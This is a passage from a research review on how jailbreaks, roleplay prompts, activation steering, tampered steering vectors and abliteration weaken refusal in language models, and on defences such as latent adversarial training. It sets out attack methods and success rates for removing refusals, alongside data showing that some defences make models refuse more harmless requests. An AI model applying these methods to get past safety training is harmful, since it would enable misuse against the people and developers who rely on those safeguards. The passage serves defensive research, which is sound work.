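Some of these averages are below 50%, which suggests that the probes make systematic errors on unfamiliar attacks. If each method shifted the activations by a different amount, a probe could misplace the boundary between success and failure even if the methods weakened refusal along a common direction. Poor transfer is therefore compatible with a shared component. It is also compatible with the similarities that Ball and colleagues measured, because when two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, only 36% of the squared length of each lies along the other.

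Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. Across the five models, the average rate of harmful answers was 21.0% without steering and 41.0% with the best probe. The strongest text jailbreak for each model averaged 49.4%. This comparison favours text, because the researchers picked the best of many jailbreaks and limited the steering to preserve the models' general ability. Still, text attacks matched at least some attacks on activations in their results.

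### How attacks separate harmfulness from refusal

Some of the disagreement may come from treating harmfulness and refusal as one direction. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured them separately in Llama-3.1-8B, taking harmfulness from the last token of the request and refusal from a token just after it. In a late layer, three text attacks had different effects:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
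|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | Remained | Fell |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | Fell | Remained |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Fell | Fell |

A single refusal direction cannot explain all three, since PAIR prompts succeeded while the refusal signal was still active. For DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong again while the model was writing its harmful reply. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signals returned too late to change the reply.

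Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, come closest to comparing a text attack with the removal of a refusal direction. They placed harmful requests and matched harmless ones inside four roleplay scenarios and tested four models. The scenarios lowered average refusal rates from between 41.0% and 99.4% to between 0% and 10.4%. To see what had changed internally, the researchers calculated

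ratio = (δ · r) / (r · r)

where r is the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests without roleplay, and δ is the same difference with roleplay. A ratio of 1 means that the difference along r is unchanged, and 0 means that it has disappeared.

When the roleplay stopped a refusal, the ratio in the late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens where the reply begins. When the model still refused, the ratio at those reply tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The successful roleplays thus left most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in place at the request, but almost erased it along this direction where the reply begins.

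Changing the activations directly had matching effects. Restoring the lost difference brought refusals back to 100% at the best settings, and removing the direction from plain requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. These figures may be too high because the researchers used the same requests to find the directions and to test them. In a later experiment with separate test requests, undoing the effect of one part of the roleplay again increased refusals. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma, so the edit did not restore selective refusal of harmful requests.

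These results suggest that text can produce the part of a steered state that matters for refusal, at least at the tokens where the reply begins. The full states may still be very different. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, also found that only a small part of a jailbroken activation may need to change. They replaced individual components of the activations in successful jailbreaks with those from the original, refused request. Each replacement affected one token and one interpretable direction. In a Llama chat model, about six replacements restored refusal on average, while earlier methods usually failed after 20. The necessary changes can differ between jailbreaks, so a map averaged over many prompts could miss them.

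None of these studies measured how far prompts can move activations along the directions that a sensitivity map ranks highest. Researchers could record the activations' components along those directions for a large set of ordinary and jailbreak prompts, then compare their range with the push needed to stop a refusal. If the required push lay well outside the range, the direction would probably matter only to an attacker with access to the activations. If it lay inside, a prompt could plausibly exploit the direction, though the prompt's other effects on the activations might still prevent a jailbreak.

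### Routes to the activations other than text

Some systems accept inputs that never become tokens. Fort, whose scaling law describes how much output an attacker can dictate by controlling activations, gives two examples. Multimodal models take in images through an encoder, and some retrieval systems insert documents as vectors instead of text. Whoever controls the retrieval process in such a retrieval system can feed vectors directly into the model.

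Images offer much finer control than text. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, or about 1.2 million bits in total. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 312 bits. The set of possible images is still finite, so an image would also be unlikely to reproduce a steered activation exactly. But an attacker can follow a gradient by adjusting the pixels in small steps, which is much harder with words.

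Inserted vectors can also affect a reply that comes much later. In a 70-million-parameter model, Fort found that putting up to 100 tokens between the altered activations and the reply did not weaken the attack. With about 1,000 tokens in between, changing the first token's activation could still control about eight tokens of output. A retrieved document could therefore influence a reply from far back in the context, although this small model had no safety training to overcome.

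Steering vectors built from tampered data provide another route. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes example texts for a harmless purpose, such as making a model write in lower case, but makes small changes to their wording that tilt the resulting vector away from refusal. A developer who recomputes the vector will find that it matches the published texts, because the tampering is in the texts themselves. Once the developer installs the vector, the model is more likely to comply with an ordinary harmful request from any user.

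The researchers tested vectors for four harmless purposes in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the altered vectors, attacks succeeded 20% to 55% of the time, 19 to 51 percentage points more often than with clean vectors. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote and had to mark incoherent text as safe. In six of the eight cases, altering the vectors changed their intended effect on harmless prompts by at most about seven points, so a developer who tested only that effect would probably not notice the alteration.

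Removing the refusal direction from the vectors eliminated about 82% of the increase in attack success, compared with the 15% to 25% that Li and colleagues achieved with vectors nobody had tampered with. The difference makes sense because Aidakhmetov and colleagues designed their attack to align the vector with the direction that the defence removes. Models can have several refusal directions, so the defence might work less well against an attack aimed at a different one.

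## Latent adversarial training

In latent adversarial training, developers perturb a model's activations to provoke a harmful reply and adjust its weights so that it still refuses. This makes models harder to jailbreak with text, but there is less evidence that it protects them from new attacks on their activations. A sensitivity map could help choose the perturbations. In the most direct test of that idea, on image classifiers, a map did better than a standard gradient search but only about as well as an improved one.

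### How a training step works

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into a prediction. In its simplest form, the training objective is

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

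Here θ is the model's weights, y is the reply the developer wants, and the loss L is high when the model is unlikely to give that reply. The attacker chooses the perturbation δ, of length at most ε, that maximizes the loss, and the developer chooses the weights that minimize the loss under that perturbation.

In each training step, the software runs a harmful request as far as the chosen layer, computes the gradient of the attacker's objective and moves δ a short way along it. If δ is longer than ε, the software shrinks it to length ε. With a limit of 2, for example, the perturbation (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (1.2, 1.6). The software repeats this procedure, called projected gradient descent, several times. It then holds δ fixed and updates the weights to make the refusal more likely while the perturbation is in place. Each training step searches for a new perturbation because the old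 one may not work on the updated model.

A model could satisfy this objective by refusing everything, so the training also includes ordinary conversations. For Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated between adversarial training and normal fine-tuning on such conversations. For Llama-3-8B, they instead penalised the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on harmless prompts, which generally worked better.

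### Targeted and untargeted perturbations

The objective above is untargeted, because the perturbation only has to make the desired reply less likely. A perturbation that rewords the refusal or produces gibberish could score well. Stephen Casper and colleagues used this version in early 2024 to defend against backdoors and unforeseen types of attack. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced it with a targeted one, in which the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

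L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

where ỹ is a specific harmful reply. The weights then change to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. In their comparison, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. The disadvantage of targeted training is that the developer needs examples of the harmful behaviour.

Continuous adversarial training perturbs the input embeddings, as a soft prompt attack does, but limits the size of the perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with perturbations to the residual stream at four layers, each with its own limit. They perturbed the prompt's tokens but not the reply's. They included hidden layers because, they argued, models represent concepts more abstractly there, so training might address the mechanisms behind a harmful behaviour and not only the inputs that trigger it.

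The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training used the same kind of examples without perturbations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, which rewrites requests | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Forced compliant opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, a token search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
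| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompts with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement, except against PAIR. The last column combines perturbations at the embeddings and the hidden layers, so it does not show how much the hidden layers contributed. The true success rates may also be lower than reported, because the judge made many errors. After checking replies by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the successes it counted were false positives.

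Latent adversarial training reduced ordinary ability only slightly. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The method required nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training. An older defence that trains on text attacks found by GCG required 6,558 times as many as refusal training, and on Llama-2-7B it outperformed latent adversarial training on only one measure.

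Experiments with backdoors give stronger evidence that latent adversarial training generalises to inputs it did not include. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful replies whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. They trained the models to prefer harmless replies, without using the phrase. For one phrase, this training alone raised the average safety score of the triggered replies from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding latent perturbations raised it to 2.7.

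### Why perturbed embeddings help against text

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies why training on embeddings that no text can produce might protect a model from text attacks. The paper analyzes a small transformer with linear attention, which is much simpler than an LLM. Its prompt contains solved examples of a regression problem, followed by a new case to predict. During training, an attacker can shift the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last few examples before the model embeds them.

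Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the model's error under this attack. The bound falls as ε grows, so training against larger embedding perturbations gives a better guarantee against changes to the input. However, they treat inputs as continuous vectors, while a real attacker has to choose discrete tokens. The actual error also may not fall when the bound does.

Their limit also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which should be neither too large nor too small. Roughly speaking, a large singular value can carry an attack beyond the range covered in training. For example, an input change of length 0.5 along a direction with a singular value of 4 moves the embedding by 2, which is out of range if training covers only embedding changes up to length 1. Fu and Wang therefore penalize variance in the singular values. In tests on six language models and six jailbreaks, this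 gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness than ordinary continuous training. The penalty uses a sensitivity measure to make the embedding step more even across directions, not to choose perturbations.

### Random noise at fragile layers

Training on random noise requires no search for a perturbation. Gu and colleagues added noise at layers where their random attacks had succeeded and trained the models to keep giving their original, safe replies. The noise again had the same norm as the activation. This method uses a simple map that shows which layers are vulnerable but not which directions.

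After only 20 training steps, they averaged the new weights with the original ones. They chose the largest share of the new weights, up to 50%, that kept accuracy on common-sense questions within five points of the original model's. The table shows attack success averaged over the worst layer and its nearest neighbours.

| Model | Share of new weights | Attack success before | Attack success after |
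|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 32% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50% | 57% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 40% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 35% | 28% |

The drop ranged from 7 to 35 points. It was smallest in the model that kept only 10% of the new weights, so the limit on lost accuracy may have weakened the defence there. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by one to five points in five models and rose by nine in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

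Some of the improvement was a general increase in refusals. Without perturbation, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answered 15.7% of harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark after training, down from 62.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share fell only from 37.1% to 33.4%. Gu and colleagues did not compare fragile layers with randomly chosen ones, so their results don't show whether knowing which layers were vulnerable made the training more effective.

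### Removing the refusal direction during training

In 2025, Lei Yu and colleagues introduced refusal feature adversarial training, which replaces the search for a perturbation with a fixed calculation. The perturbation pushes a harmful prompt's activation against the averaged refusal direction, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* that some coordinates of this direction matter more than others. They pair harmful with harmless prompts, measure how much each coordinate of the difference in activations varies between pairs, and perturb only the most stable coordinates. For example, they would choose a coordinate with differences of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 across three pairs over one with differences of 6, 0 and 3.

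However, stability is a questionable guide to importance. A coordinate that is always the same for harmful and harmless prompts has no variance, so the method would rank it first even though removing a difference of zero changes nothing. A sensitivity map would instead rank changes by their effect on the reply.

Yi and colleagues also try to undo needless refusals while the model runs. At each layer, a classifier estimates whether a prompt is borderline, meaning harmless but suspicious-looking, rather than plainly harmless. If the estimate is above a threshold, the method changes the activation just enough to bring the estimate below it. They intend this to leave refusals of harmful requests intact. But the classifier learns to separate borderline prompts from plainly harmless ones, not from harmful ones, so if it mistook a harmful prompt for a borderline one, the method would push the activation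 towards the harmless side.

### Choosing perturbations by their effect on later layers

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to using a sensitivity map to train language models. They object that searching for one harmful reply, or removing one refusal direction, exposes the model to only one kind of failure at a time. They search for a set of directions that, when added at an early layer, cause large and varied changes at a later one. Like MELBO, this search needs no example of a harmful reply.

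For each direction, the method averages the change at the later layer over a batch of harmful requests. This average is large only if the direction has a similar effect on many of them. The method puts the averages side by side in a matrix and maximises the sum of its singular values, which favours changes that are large and that differ between directions. If two directions each cause an average change of length 3, the sum is 6 when the changes are at right angles and about 4.2 when they are identical.

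The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all of these perturbations while staying close to its original predictions on harmless requests. Chen and colleagues compared this method with others on seven text attacks. The first number in the table is the average harmfulness score across the attacks, calculated from their results for each attack. The second is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

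| Choice of perturbation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.4 / 5.6% | 15.7 / 10.0% | 50.8 / 1.2% |
| Gradient search for a harmful reply | 10.2 / 21.5% | 6.6 / 38.4% | 12.7 / 4.7% |
| Removal of the refusal direction | 8.9 / 16.7% | 7.2 / 29.9% | 12.1 / 3.6% |
| Large and varied changes | 4.1 / 12.5% | 4.2 / 19.5% | 5.3 / 4.2% |

The difference was greatest for an attack that hides the request in code. The older methods reduced the attack's score on Qwen2.5-7B from 23.3 to only about 19 or 20, while the new one reduced it to 6.3. Some of the new directions made the model reply in code during training, which may explain the difference.

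These results favour choosing perturbations by their effect on later activations, but they do not isolate the effect of that choice, because the new method trained on many directions at once and the gradient search on only one. In a follow-up test on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 least similar of 512 directions worked as well as the full set, and both worked better than one targeted direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number. A comparison with 64 randomly chosen directions, or with 64 separate gradient searches for different harmful replies, would test this more directly.

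### Training on the top Fisher direction

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sensitivity map in the strict sense, but for image classifiers. The method computes the Fisher matrix at the input image, takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and shifts each pixel up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of the corresponding eigenvector entry. The classifier then trains on both the original and altered images.

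The full Fisher matrix for a small colour image has 3,072 rows and columns. With ten classes, however, the method can find the same eigenvector from a ten-by-ten matrix, so the map takes little compute. This shortcut would not carry over easily to language models, where vocabulary tokens take the place of classes. In the gpt-oss models, it would replace a 2,880-row matrix for one activation with a 201,088-row matrix.

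Wei and colleagues compared this method with several kinds of gradient search, including their own improved version, which maximises both the classification error and the KL divergence. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. AutoAttack and CW are gradient-based attacks on the trained classifier.

| Choice of perturbation | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, CW | Median top eigenvalue |
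|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search for classification errors | 78.9% | 62.4% | 46.2% | 0.144 |
| Search for high KL divergence | 80.7% | 64.9% | 48.7% | 0.301 |
| Improved search for both | 81.9% | 70.2% | 60.3% | 0.113 |
| Top Fisher direction | 82.7% | 70.5% | 55.3% | 0.029 |

The Fisher direction was clearly better than the standard search, but its results against the improved search were mixed. The two performed almost equally under AutoAttack, while the improved search was five points better under CW. The improved search was also slightly better under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The map therefore seems to help mainly by directing training towards changes in the whole prediction, and a gradient search with the right objective can also do this.

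Another reason for caution about language models is that the training worked less well on a vision transformer, whose gradients varied more than those of the other classifiers. The published algorithm also does not check which of the eigenvector's two signs is more harmful, so in a language model half of the training could be wasted on perturbations that strengthen refusal.

None of these experiments trains a language model on its top Fisher directions and compares the result with that of a gradient search using the same number and length of perturbations. The advantage of map-guided training is therefore unproven for language models, although Chen and colleagues' results are encouraging.

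### Harder examples and cheaper training

Training can also change how much each perturbed example counts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to examples on which the model currently does badly. They replace the average loss with

τ log(average of exp(L/τ))

plus a term that limits how far the weights can depart from equality. The smaller τ is, the more the hardest examples dominate. With losses of 1, 1 and 4, the last example has about 91% of the weight at τ = 1 but only 40% at τ = 10.

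Zhang and colleagues added this reweighting to three existing methods that perturb embeddings, and the largest gains came where the original method had left the model most vulnerable. With one method, the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 44.1% to 20.6%. With another, the rate on Zephyr-7B fell from 1.25% to zero, but with 40 requests per attack this is a difference of about two replies. The reweighting uses information about which examples are difficult, so a developer could combine it with a sensitivity map, which would add information about directions.

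Sensitivity measurements can also reduce the computation needed for the search. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied language models that classify text. They note that an eight-step gradient search takes about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. To reduce this, they score each neuron in the feed-forward layers by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, then leave out the lowest-scoring 25%. They use this smaller model to find the perturbation, then train the full model on it.

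He et al. also leave the original weights fixed and train only a small correction to the activations in a few dimensions. Correcting the last token alone worked poorly, and they prove that attention can carry perturbations from earlier tokens past such a correction. Covering several tokens near the end of the prompt worked better, as did placing the correction in an early or middle layer. Guided by a map, the two changes together reduced computation by 29.6% and the number of trained parameters to 0.0118% of the total, with a moderate loss of robustness.

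### Attacks on the trained models

An attacker who knows about the training can search for a new perturbation that works on the finished model. The attacker can also use different layers, or ignore the length limit used in training. The main tests of these defences mostly do not cover such an attacker:

| Defence | Attacks in the main tests |
|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Six text attacks, plus attempts by hand |
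| Gu and colleagues | Random noise at every layer |
| Yi and colleagues | Five text attacks that disguise requests |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven text attacks |
| Fu and Wang | Six text attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unmodified requests and three kinds of text jailbreak |
| He and colleagues | Added strings of tokens |
| Wei and colleagues | Gradient-based attacks on images |

Some of these tests adapt to the defence. GCG uses the gradients of the model it attacks, so an attacker running it on the trained model can exploit any weakness that a text prompt can trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to jailbreak their Llama-3-8B model by hand. This was relatively difficult, but they succeeded by disguising a request as a question about history. Gu and colleagues looked for the new worst layer after training, but they used random noise again and did not report a new gradient-based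 attack.

In a more demanding test, Mishra and colleagues used steering to stop most refusals, as counted by keywords, in a version of Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training. This suggests that good results against text attacks do not carry over to an attacker who can change activations freely. Schwinn and Geisler's stronger embedding attack on circuit breaking is another warning that a defence can look robust because the search for attacks was poor.

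### Whether sensitive directions disappear or move

Successful training could make the model less sensitive in every direction, or it could protect the directions used in training and leave others exposed. Gu and colleagues' results show signs of both. The most vulnerable layer changed in all six models, for example from layer 27 to layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 14 to 19 in its Instruct version. But attacks on the new worst layer succeeded less often than attacks on the old one had before training, falling from 44% to 25% in the first model and from 36% to 13% in the second. Training therefore reduced the peak vulnerability, at least to random noise. Chance may explain some of the changes in layer, since several layers had similar success rates.

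The image classifiers allow a stricter test, because if the top Fisher eigenvalue falls, no direction can still be as sensitive as the top one was. Training on the top Fisher direction reduced the median eigenvalue to a fifth of its value under standard training. This is good evidence that the training lowered local sensitivity overall.

However, low local sensitivity was a poor guide to robustness. The classifier trained with a search for high KL divergence had twice the median eigenvalue of the classifier with standard training, yet it was more accurate under both attacks. The classifiers trained with the improved search and with the Fisher direction had almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack, although their eigenvalues differed by a factor of four. One possible reason is that a Fisher matrix also shrinks when a model becomes more confident. Another is that training may widen the plateau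 around an input without removing the edge beyond it, so a larger push in the same direction could still succeed.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to unlearn hazardous facts about biology and cybersecurity, with and without latent perturbations, then retrained them on just two examples. Models trained without the perturbations regained 74.7% of the test score they had lost, compared with 59.9% for models trained with them. Latent training made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it was probably still there. The researchers say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the training removes the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour.

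### Whether complete protection must cost usefulness

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* contains a theorem about what would happen if training removed every refusal-escape direction, that is, every local way to weaken refusal without changing the harmful meaning of a request. The theorem shows that exact removal can conflict with useful behaviour on harmless requests, under these assumptions:

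- At each harmful input, only a particular set of directions affects how the model interprets the harm.
- The attention and feed-forward steps do the work of removing the refusal-escape directions, which determines exactly how those steps must behave throughout a region of harmful inputs.
- Useful replies also determine exactly how the same steps must behave throughout a region of harmless inputs.
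- Both regions lie within one connected region where the relevant functions are analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point.
- The two requirements do not come from the same analytic function.

The proof uses the fact that an analytic function's values on one interval determine its values everywhere. If such a function equals x² between 0 and 1, it must equal x² on the whole line, so it cannot equal x³ between 2 and 3. In the same way, the behaviour needed for harmful inputs would determine the behaviour for harmless ones.

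This argument depends on exact removal. The function x² + 0.001e^(5(x − 1)) differs from x² by at most 0.001 between 0 and 1, but by about 22 at x = 3. Removing almost all of a model's refusal-escape directions could likewise leave great freedom in how it handles harmless requests. The researchers leave the drawbacks of partial removal to future work. They think the two requirements probably differ in every real model, but they do not prove it.

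The assumption of a single connected region is also restrictive. Some models send different tokens through different sub-networks, and the functions are analytic only where that routing stays the same. If harmful and harmless prompts took different routes, the theorem would not apply to them together.

None of the training methods here attempts exact removal, so the theorem does not explain the needless refusals they cause. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, training with a gradient search raised Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 10.0% to 38.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues, who developed that type of training, found that their own version of Llama-3-8B still answered almost all harmless requests. The two groups trained their models separately and used different prompts, so a defence's low refusal rate on one set of harmless requests may not hold on another.

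The strength of the training matters too. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a learned weighting of hard examples, average attack success fell to zero, but the model's score on 40 simple harmless requests fell to 65%. When they recalculated the weighting at each step instead, attack success was 4.5% and the model was about as useful as after ordinary continuous training.

Safety can improve without more needless refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues' varied perturbations produced lower harmfulness scores and fewer needless refusals than the gradient search did. Their training data included other borderline prompts from the benchmark they used to count needless refusals, so the models may refuse unfamiliar kinds of harmless requests more often than they did on this benchmark.

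## Whether sensitivity maps help defenders or attackers more

Defenders probably gain more from sensitivity maps than attackers do, mainly because attackers already have simpler methods that work. But most of the measured benefits to defenders come from refusal directions and activation attacks, not from maps that rank directions by sensitivity. Researchers have measured gains on open-weight models and for steering vectors, but the case for closed models and for systems that accept images or retrieved vectors rests largely on reasoning about access.

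### Attacks on open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model can map it, so attackers and defenders can get the same information. An attacker with the weights can edit them to remove refusals permanently, so how much a map helps an attacker depends on whether it makes this easier.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, from November 2026, measured how well refusal removal works on recent models. It compared older and newer releases from four model families. Three of the methods it tested remove estimated refusal directions, while a fourth optimises weight changes without estimating one. Every method had the same search budget and limit on side effects. An automated judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

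| Older → newer release | Refusals before editing | After direction-based methods (mean) | After optimisation-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 77% → 90% | 31% → 42% | 6% → 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88% → 89% | 61% → 66% | 27% → 1% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83% → 84% | 21% → 58% | 13% → 11% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 56% → 74% | 14% → 13% | 5% → 4% |

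Refusal became harder to remove with some methods but not all. Editing out the averaged refusal direction failed completely on Gemma-4-31B, which still refused 90.1% of the requests, but the optimisation-based method cut refusals to 0.6%. An attacker who tried all four methods and kept the best result for each model would have cut refusals in the newer models to between 0.6% and 14.0%.

The differences between releases are uncertain because each result comes from a single run. On a smaller pair of Qwen models, a second run changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Only the increase for direction-based methods in OLMo was clearly larger than this variation. The results also underestimate what attackers can achieve. Other people had already published edited versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B that refused 1.4% and 0.7% of the requests, with average ability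 within a point of the original. A second classifier judged about 75% of the non-refusing replies from the study's own edited models to be harmful.

The two smaller models provide the closest test of whether a map helps an attacker. One extra method used Jacobians to find the part of the refusal signal that later layers rely on. After an edit with this method, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 52.6% of the requests, compared with 4.7% to 20.6% for the other four methods. Qwen3.5-4B refused 73.8%, compared with 18.0% to 54.6%.

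This result may be too pessimistic, because the study adapted the original method and used Jacobians fitted on non-chat text. But the exact Jacobian also did worst in Mack's comparison, and finite pushes did best. A map built from larger pushes might therefore be more useful to an attacker, though *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* did not test one.

Defenders can also use knowledge of refusal directions to mislead attackers. The study cites a defence that planted decoy directions in Llama-3-8B and cut one attack's success rate from 88.7% to 18%. This defence may be much less useful against a method that does not estimate a direction.

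### Repairing fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning an open model for a new task can weaken its refusal training, and organisations often deploy fine-tuned models from public repositories without repeating that training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a repair that needs no further training. They compute a safety direction v from the original instruction-trained model and apply the same change to models derived from it. For a weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the change is

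ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

This multiplies the matrix's output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. If λ is 0.2, for example, an output of 3 units along v becomes 3.6.

Han and Takahashi scored the models from 0 to 100 on four measures, with higher scores always better. The table shows the average change after the repair, so a negative number under "needless refusals" means the models refused more harmless requests.

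| Original model | Models repaired | Safety | Cyber misuse | Needless refusals | General ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

In the smallest Llama family, the repair raised average safety above that of the original model. But three of the eight models got worse overall, and the larger models had a worse trade-off. The scores are also noisy. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of the replies, and using one judge instead of the majority could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi did not test attacks designed to defeat the repair.

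In their results, the cosine similarity between the refusal directions of a derived model and its original ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 in the small Llama family and from 0.71 to 0.98 in the small Qwen family. Similarity did not reliably predict the benefit, since one model with a low similarity gained 6.5 points overall while another with a similarity near 1 gained only 0.1. Defenders and attackers would therefore both have to test how well a direction transfers to each derived model.

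### Closed models reached through text

Only the developer of a closed model, and any evaluators given access to its activations, can map the model directly. An attacker could map an open model instead, but the coordinates of its activations may not represent the same things in the closed model. Han and Takahashi cite research that transfers steering between model families by learning a mapping between their activations, but learning this mapping would normally require activations from both models. Even with an accurate map, the attacker would need a prompt that moves the activations far enough in the right direction.

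Attackers may find it easier to repeat a request many times than to use a sensitivity map. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 replies to each request were randomly sampled, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An attacker on a closed service might find it harder to send so many requests unnoticed, but would need no knowledge of the model's activations.

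The developer can use activations to measure this risk more cheaply. Angell and colleagues steer a model so that harmful replies become more common, then correct for the steering. If p is the original model's probability of giving a reply, q is the steered model's, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, then k replies from the steered model give

estimated risk = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

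Suppose the only harmful reply has a probability of 0.0002 in the original model and 0.1 in the steered one. It then appears in about a tenth of the steered samples, and each appearance is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.002, so the average is the correct 0.0002.

This method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the comparison is weak at very low probabilities. If the probability of a harmful reply is 1 in 10,000, a reference set of 10,000 ordinary replies contains only about one harmful reply, so the reference is unreliable.

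The choice of steering vector matters because strong steering can produce many replies that the original model would almost never give. These replies get very little weight, so the estimate depends on a few unusual samples. A defender therefore wants a direction that makes harmful replies more common but otherwise changes the model as little as possible. A sensitivity map might help find one. Angell and colleagues instead used the averaged refusal direction and an automated search for the best steering strength.

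The estimates also reveal differences that a few samples would miss. For one request, a plain rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. Estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70% well. But the split was random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests. Predicting the risk from new kinds of requests would be harder.

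Angell and colleagues point out that an attacker could also use these estimates to guide a jailbreak search towards promising wordings. This would require the target model's weights, so for a closed model the developer has the advantage.

### Activation attacks as a stress test

Che and colleagues argue that developers should test a model under stronger attacks than its users can mount, just as engineers design buildings to carry more than their expected load. They tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to forget hazardous biology. They used five text attacks and six attacks on the model's internals, including changes to its activations or embeddings, fine-tuning, and pruning, which removes some of the weights.

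Testing with text attacks alone could be misleading. The model version that best balanced forgetting with general ability answered 26% of the biology questions correctly, which is close to guessing. The best text attack raised this to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, near the original model's 70%.

Across the 65 versions, the success of activation and embedding attacks correlated with the success of text attacks. Che and colleagues also used each version's results under other attacks to predict its worst result under text attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when the predictors were all text attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks.

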